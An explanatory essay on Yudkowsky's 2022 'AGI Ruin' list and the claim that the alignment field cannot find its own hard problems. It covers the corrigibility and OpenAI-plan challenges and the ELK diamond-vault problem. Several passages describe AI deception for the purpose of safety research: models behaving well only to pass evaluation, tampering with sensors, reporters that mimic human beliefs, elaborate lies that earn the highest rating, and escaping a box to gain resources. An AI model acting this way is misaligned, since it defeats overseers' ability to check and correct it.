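# The claim that the AI alignment field cannot find its own hard problems

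## What the 2022 list says about the alignment field

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Researchers in AI companies, universities and nonprofit institutes work on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people who started the field, posted *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* on the web forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022. The first 36 of its 43 numbered items concern AI itself and the situation its builders face. The last seven concern the people trying to make AI safe. In those items, Yudkowsky wrote that the field was making no real progress and had no plan, and that almost nobody in it could find the hardest problems unless he pointed them out.

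Yudkowsky, born in 1979, is a self-taught American researcher and writer. In 2000 he founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original goal was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that giving such an AI human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute shifted most of its research to that problem. From 2013 to 2018 it worked mainly on the problem's mathematical foundations. In 2020 its leaders became pessimistic about whether their own research directions, or the field's, would produce results in time.

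The 2022 list therefore came from people who had lost confidence in their own work as well as in everyone else's. In item 23 Yudkowsky admits that MIRI's researchers looked for a consistent mathematical description of an AI that allows people to switch it off, and did not find one. MIRI has since turned to the public and to governments. Its paper *The Problem* (2024) calls human extinction the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligent AI with something like present methods, and reports that MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction without an aggressive policy response at "upward of 90%". The pessimists in this debate are Yudkowsky, MIRI's president Nate Soares and others who think catastrophe is nearly certain on the present course.

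### AGI and the first critical try

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Near the top of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky sets a low bar for aligning one. He would accept an AGI that carries out one enormous engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, even without mathematical proof of safety or an exact match with human values. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment," he writes. He complains that the field is not on course to meet even this standard.

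The reason is what he calls the first critical try, the first time anyone runs an AI able to kill everyone. Before then, engineers can learn from mistakes with weaker systems. A bad enough mistake on the first critical try would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Yudkowsky attributes nearly all of the danger to this fact. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed.

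Some readers took him to mean that researchers can learn nothing from experiments on weaker systems. He answers them in a later post, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, with the story of Viking 1, a NASA probe that landed on Mars in the 1970s. Its engineers expected it to need repairs, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another. The engineers had corrected the probe remotely before, but this error broke their means of correcting it. The example shows that a project can allow many retries and still be ended by a single failure. It does not show how much researchers can learn about stronger AI systems from weaker ones.

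### How the list is arranged

Three preliminary points, numbered −3 to −1, come before the main items. In Section A (items 1 to 9), which is about strategy, Yudkowsky argues that AI ability will not level off at the human level, and that the leading developers cannot solve the problem by declining to build AGI, since others would be able to build it about two years later. In his view, only a complete worldwide halt to hardware and software progress would remove that time limit. He concludes that someone must use an aligned AGI for a "pivotal act", an action large enough to prevent anyone else from building an unaligned one. MIRI now campaigns for a stop to AI development until someone solves alignment.

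Section B (items 10 to 36) covers the technical difficulties. The largest themes are the shift from safe training conditions to dangerous real ones, the gap between the goal developers train for and the goal a system ends up with, and the difficulty of reading a neural network's plans from its numbers. A few remaining items cover schemes Yudkowsky considers unworkable, such as having AIs check one another.

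Section C opens with a hopeful reader's question: surely the field is making lots of progress on all this? The closing items are his answer. In paraphrase:

37. Young scientists usually begin a hard problem full of optimism and become cautious veterans after reality has proved them wrong. If the first major failure of AGI kills everyone, nobody will live to become a veteran, so researchers should take on the veteran's pessimism now.
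38. The AI safety field is not making real progress on its lethal problems, and almost everyone in it works where they can appear to succeed. It also lacks a "recognition function", a way to tell real progress from work that only looks like it, so extra money would produce mostly noise.
39. Yudkowsky found the difficulties without anyone arguing him into them, and he has little hope for researchers who waited for someone to persuade them. He connects this ability with "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways one's own design could fail, and does not know how to teach it.
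40. Hiring celebrated geniuses from other fields will not buy great alignment work. They proved themselves where good results are quick and easy to identify, and in alignment neither they nor their funders can tell good work from bad.
41. Reading the list and agreeing with it does not make anyone a core alignment researcher; being able to write it unprompted does. Nobody else had written it by 2022, and Yudkowsky concludes that humanity still had only one person who could.
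42. There is no plan for surviving AGI. Every candidate has holes that he can point to at once, and most organisations do not even realise that they need a plan.
43. A "surviving world", meaning a course of history in which AGI does not destroy humanity, would not look like this one. It would have a written plan, would have started earlier, and would have many able people hunting for flaws in their own proposals.

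The list drew detailed replies, among them one from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and one from a group at the AI company DeepMind.

### How strong the claim is

Before making these criticisms, Yudkowsky denies in point −1 that alignment is impossible, either in principle or for ordinary human science. If a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that turn out to work, he writes, people could "probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months". He draws a comparison with machine learning, where for decades most neural networks used the sigmoid function, which passes training signals poorly through many layers. Its replacement, the ReLU, made deep networks easier to train. The ReLU is the function max(x, 0), which returns x when x is positive and zero otherwise. A schoolchild could understand it, yet researchers took decades to find it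 and to learn that it worked better.

The list is about "things we are not on course to solve in practice in time", and its closing items depend much on "in time". A field that took fifty years to discover its hard problems might be healthy by the standards of other sciences and still fail by this one. Yudkowsky also says that some of his analysis is certainly mistaken, "though not necessarily in a hopeful direction". He doesn't believe that a better field would be enough, and says at the end of item 43 that many of the worlds that handle the problem well die anyway.

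### Three meanings of "cannot"

In the closing items, Yudkowsky in effect argues that the alignment field cannot find its own hard problems. He presents one observation and two explanations for it without distinguishing them, although each needs different evidence.

Yudkowsky observes that almost nobody in the field identifies its hard problems without his help. In item 41 he says of his ability to write the list that "humanity still has only one gamepiece that can do that", and in item 43 he describes a world that leaves the job to "one tired guy with health problems". He makes a similar observation about institutions in item 42, saying that most of them have no plan. These claims are about what people have done so far, so anyone can check them, at least roughly, by looking for others who described the same difficulties without his help.

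One explanation is that the field's incentives keep it from finding its hard problems. Yudkowsky argues this in item 38, where he says researchers choose "problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper". On this account, the field may contain plenty of able people who have no reason to risk failing at a harder problem when they can get funding for an easier one. Two later remarks fit the same explanation. In item 42 Yudkowsky suspects that a few organisations see that a "pretend plan" would make them look better to funders, and in item 43 he complains of people who consider it "somebody else's job to prove those solutions wrong".

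The other explanation is that the field's members lack the ability to notice lethal difficulties. Yudkowsky calls this ability an "opaque piece of cognitive machinery" in item 39 and adds, "I do not know how to train it into others." In item 40 he says that geniuses from elsewhere probably lack "the mysterious gears simply because they're rare". He is bluntest in item 42, where he says that people "don't have an internal voice of caution". This is the most serious of the three claims and the least supported, since he does not explain what the ability consists of, as he acknowledges.

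The two explanations call for different responses. If incentives are to blame, funders can change what they reward, but if ability is to blame, better rewards will accomplish little unless they also help to find a few unusual people. A researcher who had independently described most of the same problems would be strong evidence against the claim about ability but only weak evidence against the claim about incentives, because a field with bad incentives can still contain exceptions.

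The fact that nobody else wrote such a list is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky takes it to be. He mentions one innocent explanation, that somebody might have known everything on the list but been unable to write it up comprehensibly, and says he is not particularly hopeful that this is so. A researcher who saw the same problems but didn't think they were lethal would not have written such a list either.

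### How the items depend on one another

In most branches of engineering, nobody has to foresee every hard problem, because when a bridge falls down or an engine catches fire, engineers can correct the next design. The argument in the closing items requires a reason why alignment cannot work this way. The first critical try is part of that reason, and the rest comes from item 13, where Yudkowsky considers an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. He supposes, as a guess made without other information, that this problem falls in the middle of the order in which alignment problems appear as AI becomes more capable. If so, about half of the problems will first arise after AIs have begun to deceive their developers. Researchers can try to provoke the later problems early, in the laboratory, but they have to guess which ones to provoke, produce them in the right form and find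 remedies that still work on stronger systems.

All of that takes foresight, which is why items 39 and 41 place so much weight on it. If weaker systems showed nearly all the important problems early enough, the field could find its hard problems through experiments, and the ability to write the list from scratch would matter much less.

The closing items also depend on Section B for what counts as a hard problem, so a reader who thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about the technology will not be troubled that researchers neglect the problems he names.

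Item 40 depends even more closely on item 38. Suppose a funder pays ten brilliant physicists $5 million each, the sum Yudkowsky mentions, and one of them does excellent alignment work. If the funder can recognise good work, this is a bargain, because the funder can keep that physicist, let the other nine go, and hire ten more. If nobody can recognise it, the funder cannot tell which physicist to keep, and a low rate of success becomes a hopeless one. Yudkowsky does concede that very talented outsiders, particularly if they are still in their twenties, interested and well read, have a better chance than "a random bloke off the street".

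His own suggestion has the same problem. He is somewhat more hopeful about promising large payments to anyone who has produced good work, separate from advance payments to people who might produce it. But someone would have to judge the work, and he says funders cannot tell good from bad "without me standing over their shoulders", which he lacks the stamina to do.

Item 42 could be true even if items 39 to 41 were false, because an organisation could see every difficulty on the list and still have no plan. But the claim that every proposed plan has gaping holes rests on Yudkowsky's judgement. Members of the field disagree with him, which counts for little if item 38 is right that they cannot tell good work from bad. If item 38 is wrong, their opinion of the plans should be considered. Item 43 treats the earlier complaints as signs of a world that will not survive, so it is no better supported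 than they are.

The link between items 39 and 41 is the easiest to test. In item 39, Yudkowsky says he worked out the difficulties "using the null string as input", a programmer's way of saying without any prompting. In item 41, he makes this a standard for everyone else. That step is valid only if writing such a list reveals a distinct ability, and not just the time, temperament or degree of alarm that would lead someone to write one.

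## Writing the list unprompted as a test of competence

In item 41 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's test for a core alignment researcher is whether they could have written the list unprompted. He wants people who can find and fix its mistakes, and in the copy on MIRI's website he calls that "the same ability" as writing the list. He says he was busy with other things for about five years before he wrote it up, which gave anyone else with the ability plenty of time to write the list. Nobody did, and he concludes that almost nobody else can.

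The argument has several weak points. A mathematician may spot an error in a proof she could never have devised, so more people may be able to correct the list than to write it. People who could have written it may have had better uses for their time, or may already have written most of it across papers and blog posts.

### What "unprompted" means

Yudkowsky wants people who could write the list "without anybody else prompting" them. He seems to mean that nobody had shown them the arguments, not only that nobody had asked them to write it, since in item 39 he expresses little hope for researchers who needed someone else's argument to notice the difficulties.

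On that stricter meaning, hardly anyone working on alignment in 2022 could have passed, however talented. Yudkowsky had been working on the problem for 21 years, and many researchers had learned about it from him. Someone who read his work in 2010 could not prove that they would have thought of the same things alone. The standard is also hard to reconcile with item 40, where he gives better odds to talented newcomers who "have done their reading", because that reading makes it impossible for them to pass his test.

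He thinks the ability probably includes security mindset, a term from computer security. An ordinary programmer checks that a login page lets in people who have the right password. A programmer with security mindset asks, before an attacker tries it, who else could get in, perhaps by persuading the help desk to reset the password. In alignment, a researcher with this mindset who plans to reward an AI for pleasing its users would ask whether the AI could please them by deceiving them. People find the habit hard to apply to their own work because they hope it has no flaws.

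Yudkowsky says the ability probably also involves refusing to "play out scripts", such as the young optimist's in item 37, and being able to work in a field that is in chaos. He can't teach it because he can't break it down into parts that a student could practise. By his own account, he tried "really really hard" to produce a successor before his health got worse. His failure is some evidence that the skill is hard to teach, although people who do something by instinct are often bad at explaining it.

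### Why nobody else wrote it

Paul Christiano, who then led the Alignment Research Center (ARC), replied to the list within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). The last of his 27 disagreements concerns item 41. He thinks the list mainly collects points people had made before and serves as rhetoric or teaching material, so other researchers had no reason to put writing one ahead of their own work. He also thinks Yudkowsky's sense of which ideas are important reflects Yudkowsky's own intellectual interests, so an equally good researcher would have written a different list. He says others were making more careful arguments about more important difficulties, and cites ARC's report on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, which describes at least ten difficulties.

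If Christiano is right about priorities, we can infer little from other researchers not having written the list, because those who were too busy and those who were unable would both have left no list. His argument about priorities therefore removes Yudkowsky's evidence, but only the ARC report could provide evidence that others had the ability.

In the top-rated comment on the list, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher then at MIRI, tried to supply such evidence. He went through the list and compared its items with earlier writing by himself and others. He argued that anyone who writes an overview of AI safety has to choose what to include, and does so based on what they consider most important.

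One reader checked three of Hubinger's matches and more or less accepted two, on dangers that first appear when an AI is already dangerous and on fast gains in ability that break several safety assumptions at once. He rejected the third. In item 32 Yudkowsky argues that an AI can't imitate human writing really well without doing something as powerful as human thought, which would itself be dangerous, and the reader found no such argument in Hubinger's excerpt.

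Another reader agreed that the list contained little unpublished material, but thought this missed Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody else was finding new items to add. This reader admired *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others on how a trained system can come to pursue its own goals, but he remembered it as a paper that someone had prompted. He imagined Yudkowsky reading it as a publishable version of an idea Yudkowsky already knew as "demons".

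That reply protects Yudkowsky's claim but makes it hard to test. If earlier contact with Yudkowsky's ideas disqualifies a paper, almost nothing by a MIRI researcher can count for or against it. Useful evidence would come from researchers who had little contact with him.

Hubinger then named, off the top of his head, five dangers that he thought the list had left out. One was that nobody can verify that an AI model is safe without access to the process that trained it, however well they can read its internals, because a deceptive model might have hidden its deception in encrypted form. Yudkowsky urged him to keep going and turn the dangers into a post, but said that he had been trying to list more central difficulties. Hubinger had already read *AGI Ruin*, so he could no longer pass the test of writing it unprompted, but he was finding gaps in it, which by Yudkowsky's account takes the same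 ability.

People can also stay silent for ordinary reasons. A mathematics graduate student who was moving into alignment said he had written his own list of disagreements with *AGI Ruin* and kept it private. It overlapped with Christiano's on eleven points. When Yudkowsky asked why he hadn't published it, he mentioned the work of turning notes into a proper post, his lack of a reputation, his expectation that someone better known would do it better, and his anger at *AGI Ruin*. His notes were a reaction to *AGI Ruin*, so they are no evidence that he could have written it, but they do undermine the assumption that people who have such lists publish them.

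### Whether researchers have to rediscover the problem

The same student couldn't think of another field with such a rule. Nobody tells people who work on climate change that they can't contribute unless they discovered global warming themselves.

Researchers at DeepMind made the same objection. In August 2022, eight members of its alignment team rated their agreement with each item on the list and published the results, with comments, as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). They left out names and sorted the ratings for each item from agreement to disagreement, so a reader can't follow one person's answers across items. Some respondents rated Yudkowsky's own wording and others rated short summaries, although all had read the original at some point. They also regretted using a single rating, because people often agreed with a statement but disagreed about how much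 danger followed from it.

Item 39 was one of the four items the eight respondents disagreed with most. Most of them didn't think researchers must come up with all the arguments themselves to make progress. One called the idea "wild" and said that any existing research field contradicts it. The team had summarised the item as a claim that people can't learn security mindset, but this objection is about whether researchers need to discover the problems independently. The result is therefore only weak evidence about whether the eight thought security mindset could be taught. Another respondent noted that Yudkowsky says only that *he* can't train it, which leaves open whether somebody else could.

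They were divided over item 41. One mostly agreed with it, but thought that reading the list could be one of several things that together produce real alignment research. Another said they "both could have and often literally have" written the arguments on the list that they agreed with. This person didn't find the list very useful, given what already existed, except as a way to shock people into action.

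That is the most direct denial of Yudkowsky's claim from inside a leading laboratory, but the respondent had written only the arguments they agreed with. Where they disagreed, they may have seen a mistake in Yudkowsky's reasoning or missed a danger that he had seen, and the survey answers don't show which. Since the answers are anonymous, nobody can look up the earlier writing. The eight respondents were also only part of one team. The person who ran the survey later said a few people had asked for the template, but no other group seemed to have used it.

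Yudkowsky answers the comparison with other sciences by pointing to the first critical try, which they don't face. This is a good reason to want some people with unusual foresight, but a much weaker reason to give up on everyone else. A researcher who needed persuading that AI is dangerous might still design the experiment that exposes a particular danger, or find a remedy for it.

Yudkowsky would once have failed his own test, because he missed the problem during his institute's first three years or so. One reader of the list remarked that his claim to have worked everything out from the "null string" doesn't quite fit his published essays about those years. Yudkowsky may still have found the problem without anyone arguing him into it. But if he could work on AI for years before noticing its main danger, a researcher who hasn't noticed it yet may only need more time.

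### The corrigibility trial

Later in June 2022, Yudkowsky set a test of this kind because people had asked for one. The top comment had claimed that many others could have written the list, and someone asked him why he hadn't challenged them to do it. He answered in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022) that people don't like such tests and that he didn't really believe in them himself. He expected to fail many tests that somebody else had built around something they found easy.

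The subject was corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating its operators. Yudkowsky was writing a story involving dath ilan, a fictional world whose people handle such problems better than we do. Its researchers have worked out design principles for an AI that carries out one limited task without destroying the world. Yudkowsky had written these principles in an afternoon, in about 2,200 words, and he asked readers to write something better before he published them in a day or so.

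His examples were low impact, the ability to be shut down, "myopia" (caring only about the near future) and "quantilization" (choosing at random among fairly good actions instead of taking the best one). He credited quantilization to the researcher Jessica Taylor, was unsure who had first applied myopia to corrigibility, and believed he had invented all the other such principles. He added that ideas like low impact are easy to propose but hard to make work.

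Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, posted 15 principles that he had written in about 40 minutes. Some would keep the AI from seeking resources or reasoning without limit. Others called for traps to catch bad behaviour, human oversight of the AI's plans, and ways to make its thinking readable. Yudkowsky called it the "best list so far". Kulveit thought a capable writer could use the language model GPT-3 to expand it tenfold in a few hours or days, but he saw no point in doing so. He readily agreed that nobody was better than Yudkowsky at writing fiction about alignment, but he doubted that only Yudkowsky could invent the principles.

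Readers found flaws in the entries, as people with security mindset should. Kulveit suggested an AI that ultimately wants to stop existing and can achieve this most easily by finishing its task. One reader pointed out that such an AI, if powerful, might destroy the world to make sure nobody could ever build it again.

Another entrant approached the problem as a safety engineer would. His AI would run on hardware that prevented it from changing its own program. Three identical processors would have to agree on every message, and simple circuits would cut the power if any monitor stopped reporting. The AI could propose plans, and people would reject any plan they didn't understand. The design was cautious by an engineer's standards, but a critic replied that it missed the main danger, which was that the AI might become dangerous while it was still working on a plan. An AI trying to produce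 a good plan has a reason to escape, since outside its box it could get more books and computing power.

### Kulveit's list and Yudkowsky's

A reader soon reposted Yudkowsky's principles as *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. The summary at the end lists 14. The main text adds a rule against giving the AI conscious experience. It also adds a more ambitious idea that dath ilan's experts would not yet risk, which is to build an AI that understands corrigibility well enough to fill in whatever its designers forgot.

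| Kulveit's proposal | Nearest principle in Yudkowsky's list | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Settle for a good enough result | Mild optimisation | Same idea |
| Myopia | Myopia | Same idea, which Yudkowsky had given as an example |
| Penalise the AI for its influence on distant places | Low impact | Close; Kulveit also suggests a way to measure it |
| Penalise the AI for the amount of reasoning it does | Limits on time, knowledge and effort | Close |
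| Separate modules that exchange readable messages | Thinking in concepts that operators can read | Close |
| Keep the AI unsure whether it is in a simulation | No detailed modelling of other minds | In conflict |
| Use a learned model of human values to check plans | No AI that represents its operators' true values | In conflict |
| Hidden tripwires; a wish to stop existing | None | Only in Kulveit's list |
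| None | Familiar solutions over exotic ones; off-switches in everything the AI builds | Only in Yudkowsky's list |

The conflicts reveal more than the matches. Kulveit hoped that an AI that might be in a test would behave well in case people were watching. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that wonders whether hostile aliens are simulating it and changes its behaviour to suit them, so he would rather it did not think about other minds at all. He also refused to put people's true values into a hastily built AI, because a single sign error could make a system that knows exactly what people want pursue the opposite.

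If these dangers are real, Kulveit overlooked them, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. But Kulveit's notes are too brief to show whether he had considered the objections and thought them manageable. An entrant who wrote before looking at any other comments had two similar worries, and included rules against simulating other intelligences more than the task requires and against the AI coming to believe that aliens are simulating it to manipulate it. The entrant called most of the points on that list unoriginal, so the resemblance may come from shared reading.

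### Christiano's refusal

Christiano declined to write a list and instead gave an account of what corrigibility is. He thought a collection of principles was the wrong level of abstraction for building a corrigible system or thinking about one, and that the result would be a matter of taste.

Suppose you ask someone to clean your house and they break a valuable vase. They could tell you, or they could clear up the pieces and not mention it. They could make a feeble attempt to hide the damage and deny knowing anything. Or they could buy an identical vase, put it in the same place and keep up an elaborate lie. You would prefer honesty to silence, and silence to the feeble lie. You would like the elaborate lie least if you understood it, but because it works, you notice nothing wrong and give it the best rating.

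Your ratings therefore fall as the deception grows, then jump once it succeeds. The behaviours you rate highly form two separate groups, with badly rated behaviour between them. Christiano calls a distinction like this "crisp", because it doesn't depend on exactly where anyone draws the line. Many boundaries would separate the groups, so a machine-learning system could learn to distinguish them fairly quickly. Some researchers hope that an AI that starts out honest would stay honest during training, since each small step towards deception would lower its rating.

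Christiano didn't think this hope holds up reliably. He also admitted he couldn't mathematically define a space of behaviours in which the two groups are truly separate. If anyone could, he wrote, "we'd probably be done". He offered the idea as an intuition about where to look.

His refusal exposes a problem with the trial, because a researcher who thinks the examiner has misunderstood the subject can't demonstrate the misunderstanding by answering the examiner's question. One of the eight DeepMind respondents cited Christiano's comment when rating item 23, in which Yudkowsky argues that corrigibility goes against the nature of goal-directed reasoning. The respondent mostly agreed with the item but called it misleading.

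The trial was a crude measure of ability. Yudkowsky set the task, wrote a competing answer and judged the others, without saying beforehand what would count as a pass. The entrants were volunteers with a day or so to spare, and one reader objected that the people most able to do it were probably too busy. The task also differed from the one in item 41, because entrants had to propose safeguards for a problem that Yudkowsky had already described. Although a clearly better list than his would have been strong evidence against him, the lack of one supports him only weakly, because the best candidates may never have entered.

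### The December 2022 challenge

Six months later the pessimists tried a better test. OpenAI had published an outline of its approach to alignment, which relied on AI systems to help with the research, and Yudkowsky and Soares were considering writing a critique. *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* (2022), by their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger, invited readers to write their own critiques first, so that MIRI's would be superfluous. Soares called it a chance to deprive MIRI of its habitual claim that everyone would be dead if its staff didn't keep pointing out flaws. Yudkowsky asked people to say so if they were repeating something they had heard from someone at MIRI.

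This trial was better than the first because everyone was criticising the same real document, and because looking for flaws in somebody's plan is much closer to the ability Yudkowsky cares about. His request also dealt with prompting, at least for readers who could remember where their ideas came from.

One reader spent about two hours on a critique with 13 points and then sorted them by origin. Three seemed to be the reader's own, three were more or less copies of MIRI's arguments, and the source of the other seven was unclear. The reader, whose thinking about alignment was "heavily MIRI-inspired", guessed that they might have thought of two or three of those seven if MIRI had disappeared six years earlier. On that estimate, they would have found five or six of the 13 points without MIRI.

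The points themselves are less encouraging than their number. Of the reader's three original points, two are about who at OpenAI supported the plan, and the third is a complaint that the plan amounts to building an AI to make people smarter and then trying again. The points taken from MIRI are more fundamental. One is that OpenAI had no system for noticing that an assumption was wrong and changing course. Another is that training an AI on human feedback may solve only part of the alignment problem. A single honest reader can't represent a whole field, but this is roughly the pattern Yudkowsky would expect.

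Other answers fit his view less well. One respondent answered with links to three essays they had written before the challenge, all criticizing the ideas behind OpenAI's plan. The essays covered situations where trial and error fails, the limits of splitting a problem into smaller parts, and the use of one powerful AI to control another.

Another entrant put an objection in terms of probability. Developers choose between AI models by looking at how they behave. An intelligent model that knows this will behave well whether or not it is aligned, because good behaviour is the only way to get released. So

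P(behaves well | aligned and intelligent) ≈ P(behaves well | unaligned and intelligent).

By Bayes' rule, the odds after a test that a model is aligned equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of these two probabilities. If the ratio is about 1, passing the test leaves the odds unchanged. The entrant thought the odds started very low, since most possible intelligent systems don't share human values. The argument is clear and serious, but it resembles item 31 of *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky says nobody can rely on an AI's behaviour to detect what it may want to hide. The argument also applies only to models already able to deceive their developers, and OpenAI's plan relied on getting useful help from weaker ones.

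More entries arrived over the next two months. *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T.* (2023) applied a management checklist that requires goals to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. Its author complained that OpenAI had described its goals in five words and that nobody could easily make them more specific. A manager could make that criticism of many plans without knowing anything about AI.

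The challenge showed that a fair number of people could find real faults in an alignment plan when asked. It was less informative about whether they would have looked without being asked. MIRI's staff kept writing such critiques. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* addresses a later document in which OpenAI found it reassuring that AI progress would be continuous. It replies that being able to predict a change doesn't make it safe if the change itself is extreme. The fact that MIRI wrote this critique doesn't prove that nobody else would have.

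### Teaching and measuring the skill

People have since tried to teach parts of what Yudkowsky couldn't. Vivek Hebbar set alignment exercises in 2022, and in 2024 MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, published a curriculum on safety strategy. Such training can give students practice at finding flaws. To test whether it produces the ability in item 39, someone would have to give trained and untrained researchers a plan with unfamiliar flaws, without telling them it had any, and have judges assess the answers without knowing who wrote them. Neither of the 2022 trials came close to meeting these conditions.

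Forecasting is a rougher measure of competence. If Yudkowsky sees dangers that others miss, he might also be better at predicting how AI will develop. LessWrong users argued about this in April 2026 in the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a review of the list by the user lc. One commenter said he would have made bad predictions if he had relied on MIRI's writing, which he had understood to mean that an AI would improve itself enormously within days or months, before anything comparable existed. Another answered that Yudkowsky had left the speed open as early as 2008 and had only insisted on preparing for the fastest plausible case. A third thought Christiano had predicted better than Yudkowsky, but not by a huge margin.

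This record gives little support to the idea that Yudkowsky has unique foresight. But someone can be good at seeing how things might go wrong and still misjudge how they probably will.

Participants in the same discussion also debated whether developers could train AI models to do this kind of work. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that training works best where answers are easy to check, as in software, and that models at the time were poor at conceptual research. Teachers of human students have a similar difficulty, because they can't mark answers about dangers nobody has seen yet. Another commenter disagreed with Habryka, citing published results in which AI agents had automated some safety research, including a search for new attacks on language models. Habryka replied that these were not central examples of the work needed to align a superintelligent AI.

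## Alignment difficulties that other researchers found

Unlike the two challenges of 2022, which asked people to look for problems, published research shows what people found when nobody was testing them. It counts against Yudkowsky's claim only to the extent that the discoveries didn't depend on him.

Some researchers found a problem without having read Yudkowsky or anyone he had influenced, which shows that people can find such problems without him. Others knew his work and found a problem that wasn't in it. This counts against the claim nearly as much, since Yudkowsky wants people who can find problems missing from his list. Still others took a problem that he or his colleagues had already described and made it precise enough for people to work on. That takes skill, but it doesn't show that they would have noticed the problem on their own.

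The clearest discovery made without contact with Yudkowsky came 19 years before his birth. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to step in, its builders had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really wanted. He was describing the general danger, not the particular difficulties of training a neural network.

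By the 2010s most people working on alignment had read Yudkowsky or knew someone who had. In the discussion under his list, Yudkowsky named Hans Moravec, Eric Drexler, Ed Regis, Vernor Vinge and Max More as writers who had shown him that the subject was important, though he said they hadn't argued him out of anything. He would himself fail a standard of no influence at all, so it is fairer to ask who first noticed a particular difficulty.

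### The diamond in the vault

Six months before the list appeared, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described a problem that they considered central to alignment. In their example, an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond, because the vault has too many sensors and machines for anyone to operate by hand. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera's recent footage and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI carries out the actions with the highest-rated prediction.

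Footage can look perfect even when the diamond is gone, because the AI may find a series of actions that swaps the diamond for a fake or makes the camera show a false picture. Extra cameras help only until the AI finds a way around those too. But to predict the false picture correctly, the predictor must somehow have taken the tampering into account, so its calculations contain information about it. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is how to get that information out.

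An obvious method is to add a second component, the reporter, which reads those calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope it stays honest in harder ones. But two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A "direct translator" turns the predictor's calculations into an answer, while a "human simulator" works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that.

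In every training case the person is right, so the two reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, give the same answers and get the same score. They differ only where the footage fools people, and there the human simulator confirms their mistake.

Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution by alternating between two roles, a "builder" who proposes a training method and a "breaker" who describes a case in which it would fail. In one round, the builder proposes having a person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then label what really happened. The breaker replies that a reporter could match these labels by simulating a very thorough human who checks for every trick people can think of, but that it would still miss a trick based on physics no human understands.

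Next, the builder has AI assistants teach people more science, so that fewer tricks are beyond their understanding. The breaker answers that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors, may learn useful facts with less computation than any process that people can follow. The assistants would then need far more computing power than the AI they were supposed to keep up with.

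A later proposal is to penalise reporters that wait for the end of the predictor's calculations. The predictor works out the theft before the final footage, so an honest reporter could answer early. The breaker then imagines a careful robber who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the robber controls the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the theft hasn't happened yet. A dishonest reporter can therefore answer sooner than an honest one.

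None of the methods worked in the worst case. The three researchers spent much of their long report arguing against their own proposals, contrary to Yudkowsky's complaint in item 43 that people propose solutions and leave others to prove them wrong.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (ELK) does not claim to have discovered the problem. It says that readers who find the problem important should give "significant epistemic credit" to researchers at MIRI, who had been interested in it long before. It also cites an earlier discussion by Yudkowsky, "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger", as containing essentially the same counterexample as the paper's human simulator, and relates its method to an essay he wrote in 2015. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, had spent a long time around MIRI. The paper therefore made an old problem precise, although some of the obstacles it identified were new.

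*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) made the problem even more precise. It represents the world as a diagram of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. In its example, an AI receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and someone asks it whether the sun was shining. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so they can reward only answers that look right given what they can observe.

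Friedl and colleagues proved that no method of training on feedback about behaviour alone can guarantee an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. An honest AI and one that imitates its evaluators can both perform as well as possible, so performance gives no basis for selecting the honest one. The theorem does not rule out methods that examine an AI's internal workings, or methods that usually succeed but are not guaranteed to. Christiano and colleagues had already concluded, less formally, that they would need to look beyond behaviour. They had hoped to be well on the way to solving the problem by the end of 2022, or at least to understand what makes it hard. The theorem provides part of that understanding, but it came about three and a half years after that date.

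### Christiano's ten difficulties

In a footnote to *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano listed ten difficulties from the ELK report off the top of his head. He thought about half of them overlapped with Yudkowsky's list in *AGI Ruin*, and the others were if anything more important. The footnote is specific enough for readers to compare the two lists item by item.

| Difficulty in Christiano's footnote | Nearest items in the 2022 list | Overlap |
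|---|---|---|
| An AI can tamper with the sensors that define its goal | 18, 19 | Clear |
| The tampering may rely on facts that people wouldn't recognise even after long study | 28, 30, 36 | Clear |
| Human science, even if automated, may learn more slowly than gradient descent | 30, 33 | Partial |
| An AI trained on human judgments learns human errors | 20 | Clear |
| Even with error-free training data, an AI can reuse its model of a human to produce answers | 20 | Partial |
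| Even without such a model, imitating people may be simpler to learn than translating honestly | None | None |
| Known methods seem to stop at questions people could answer with more computing power | None | None |
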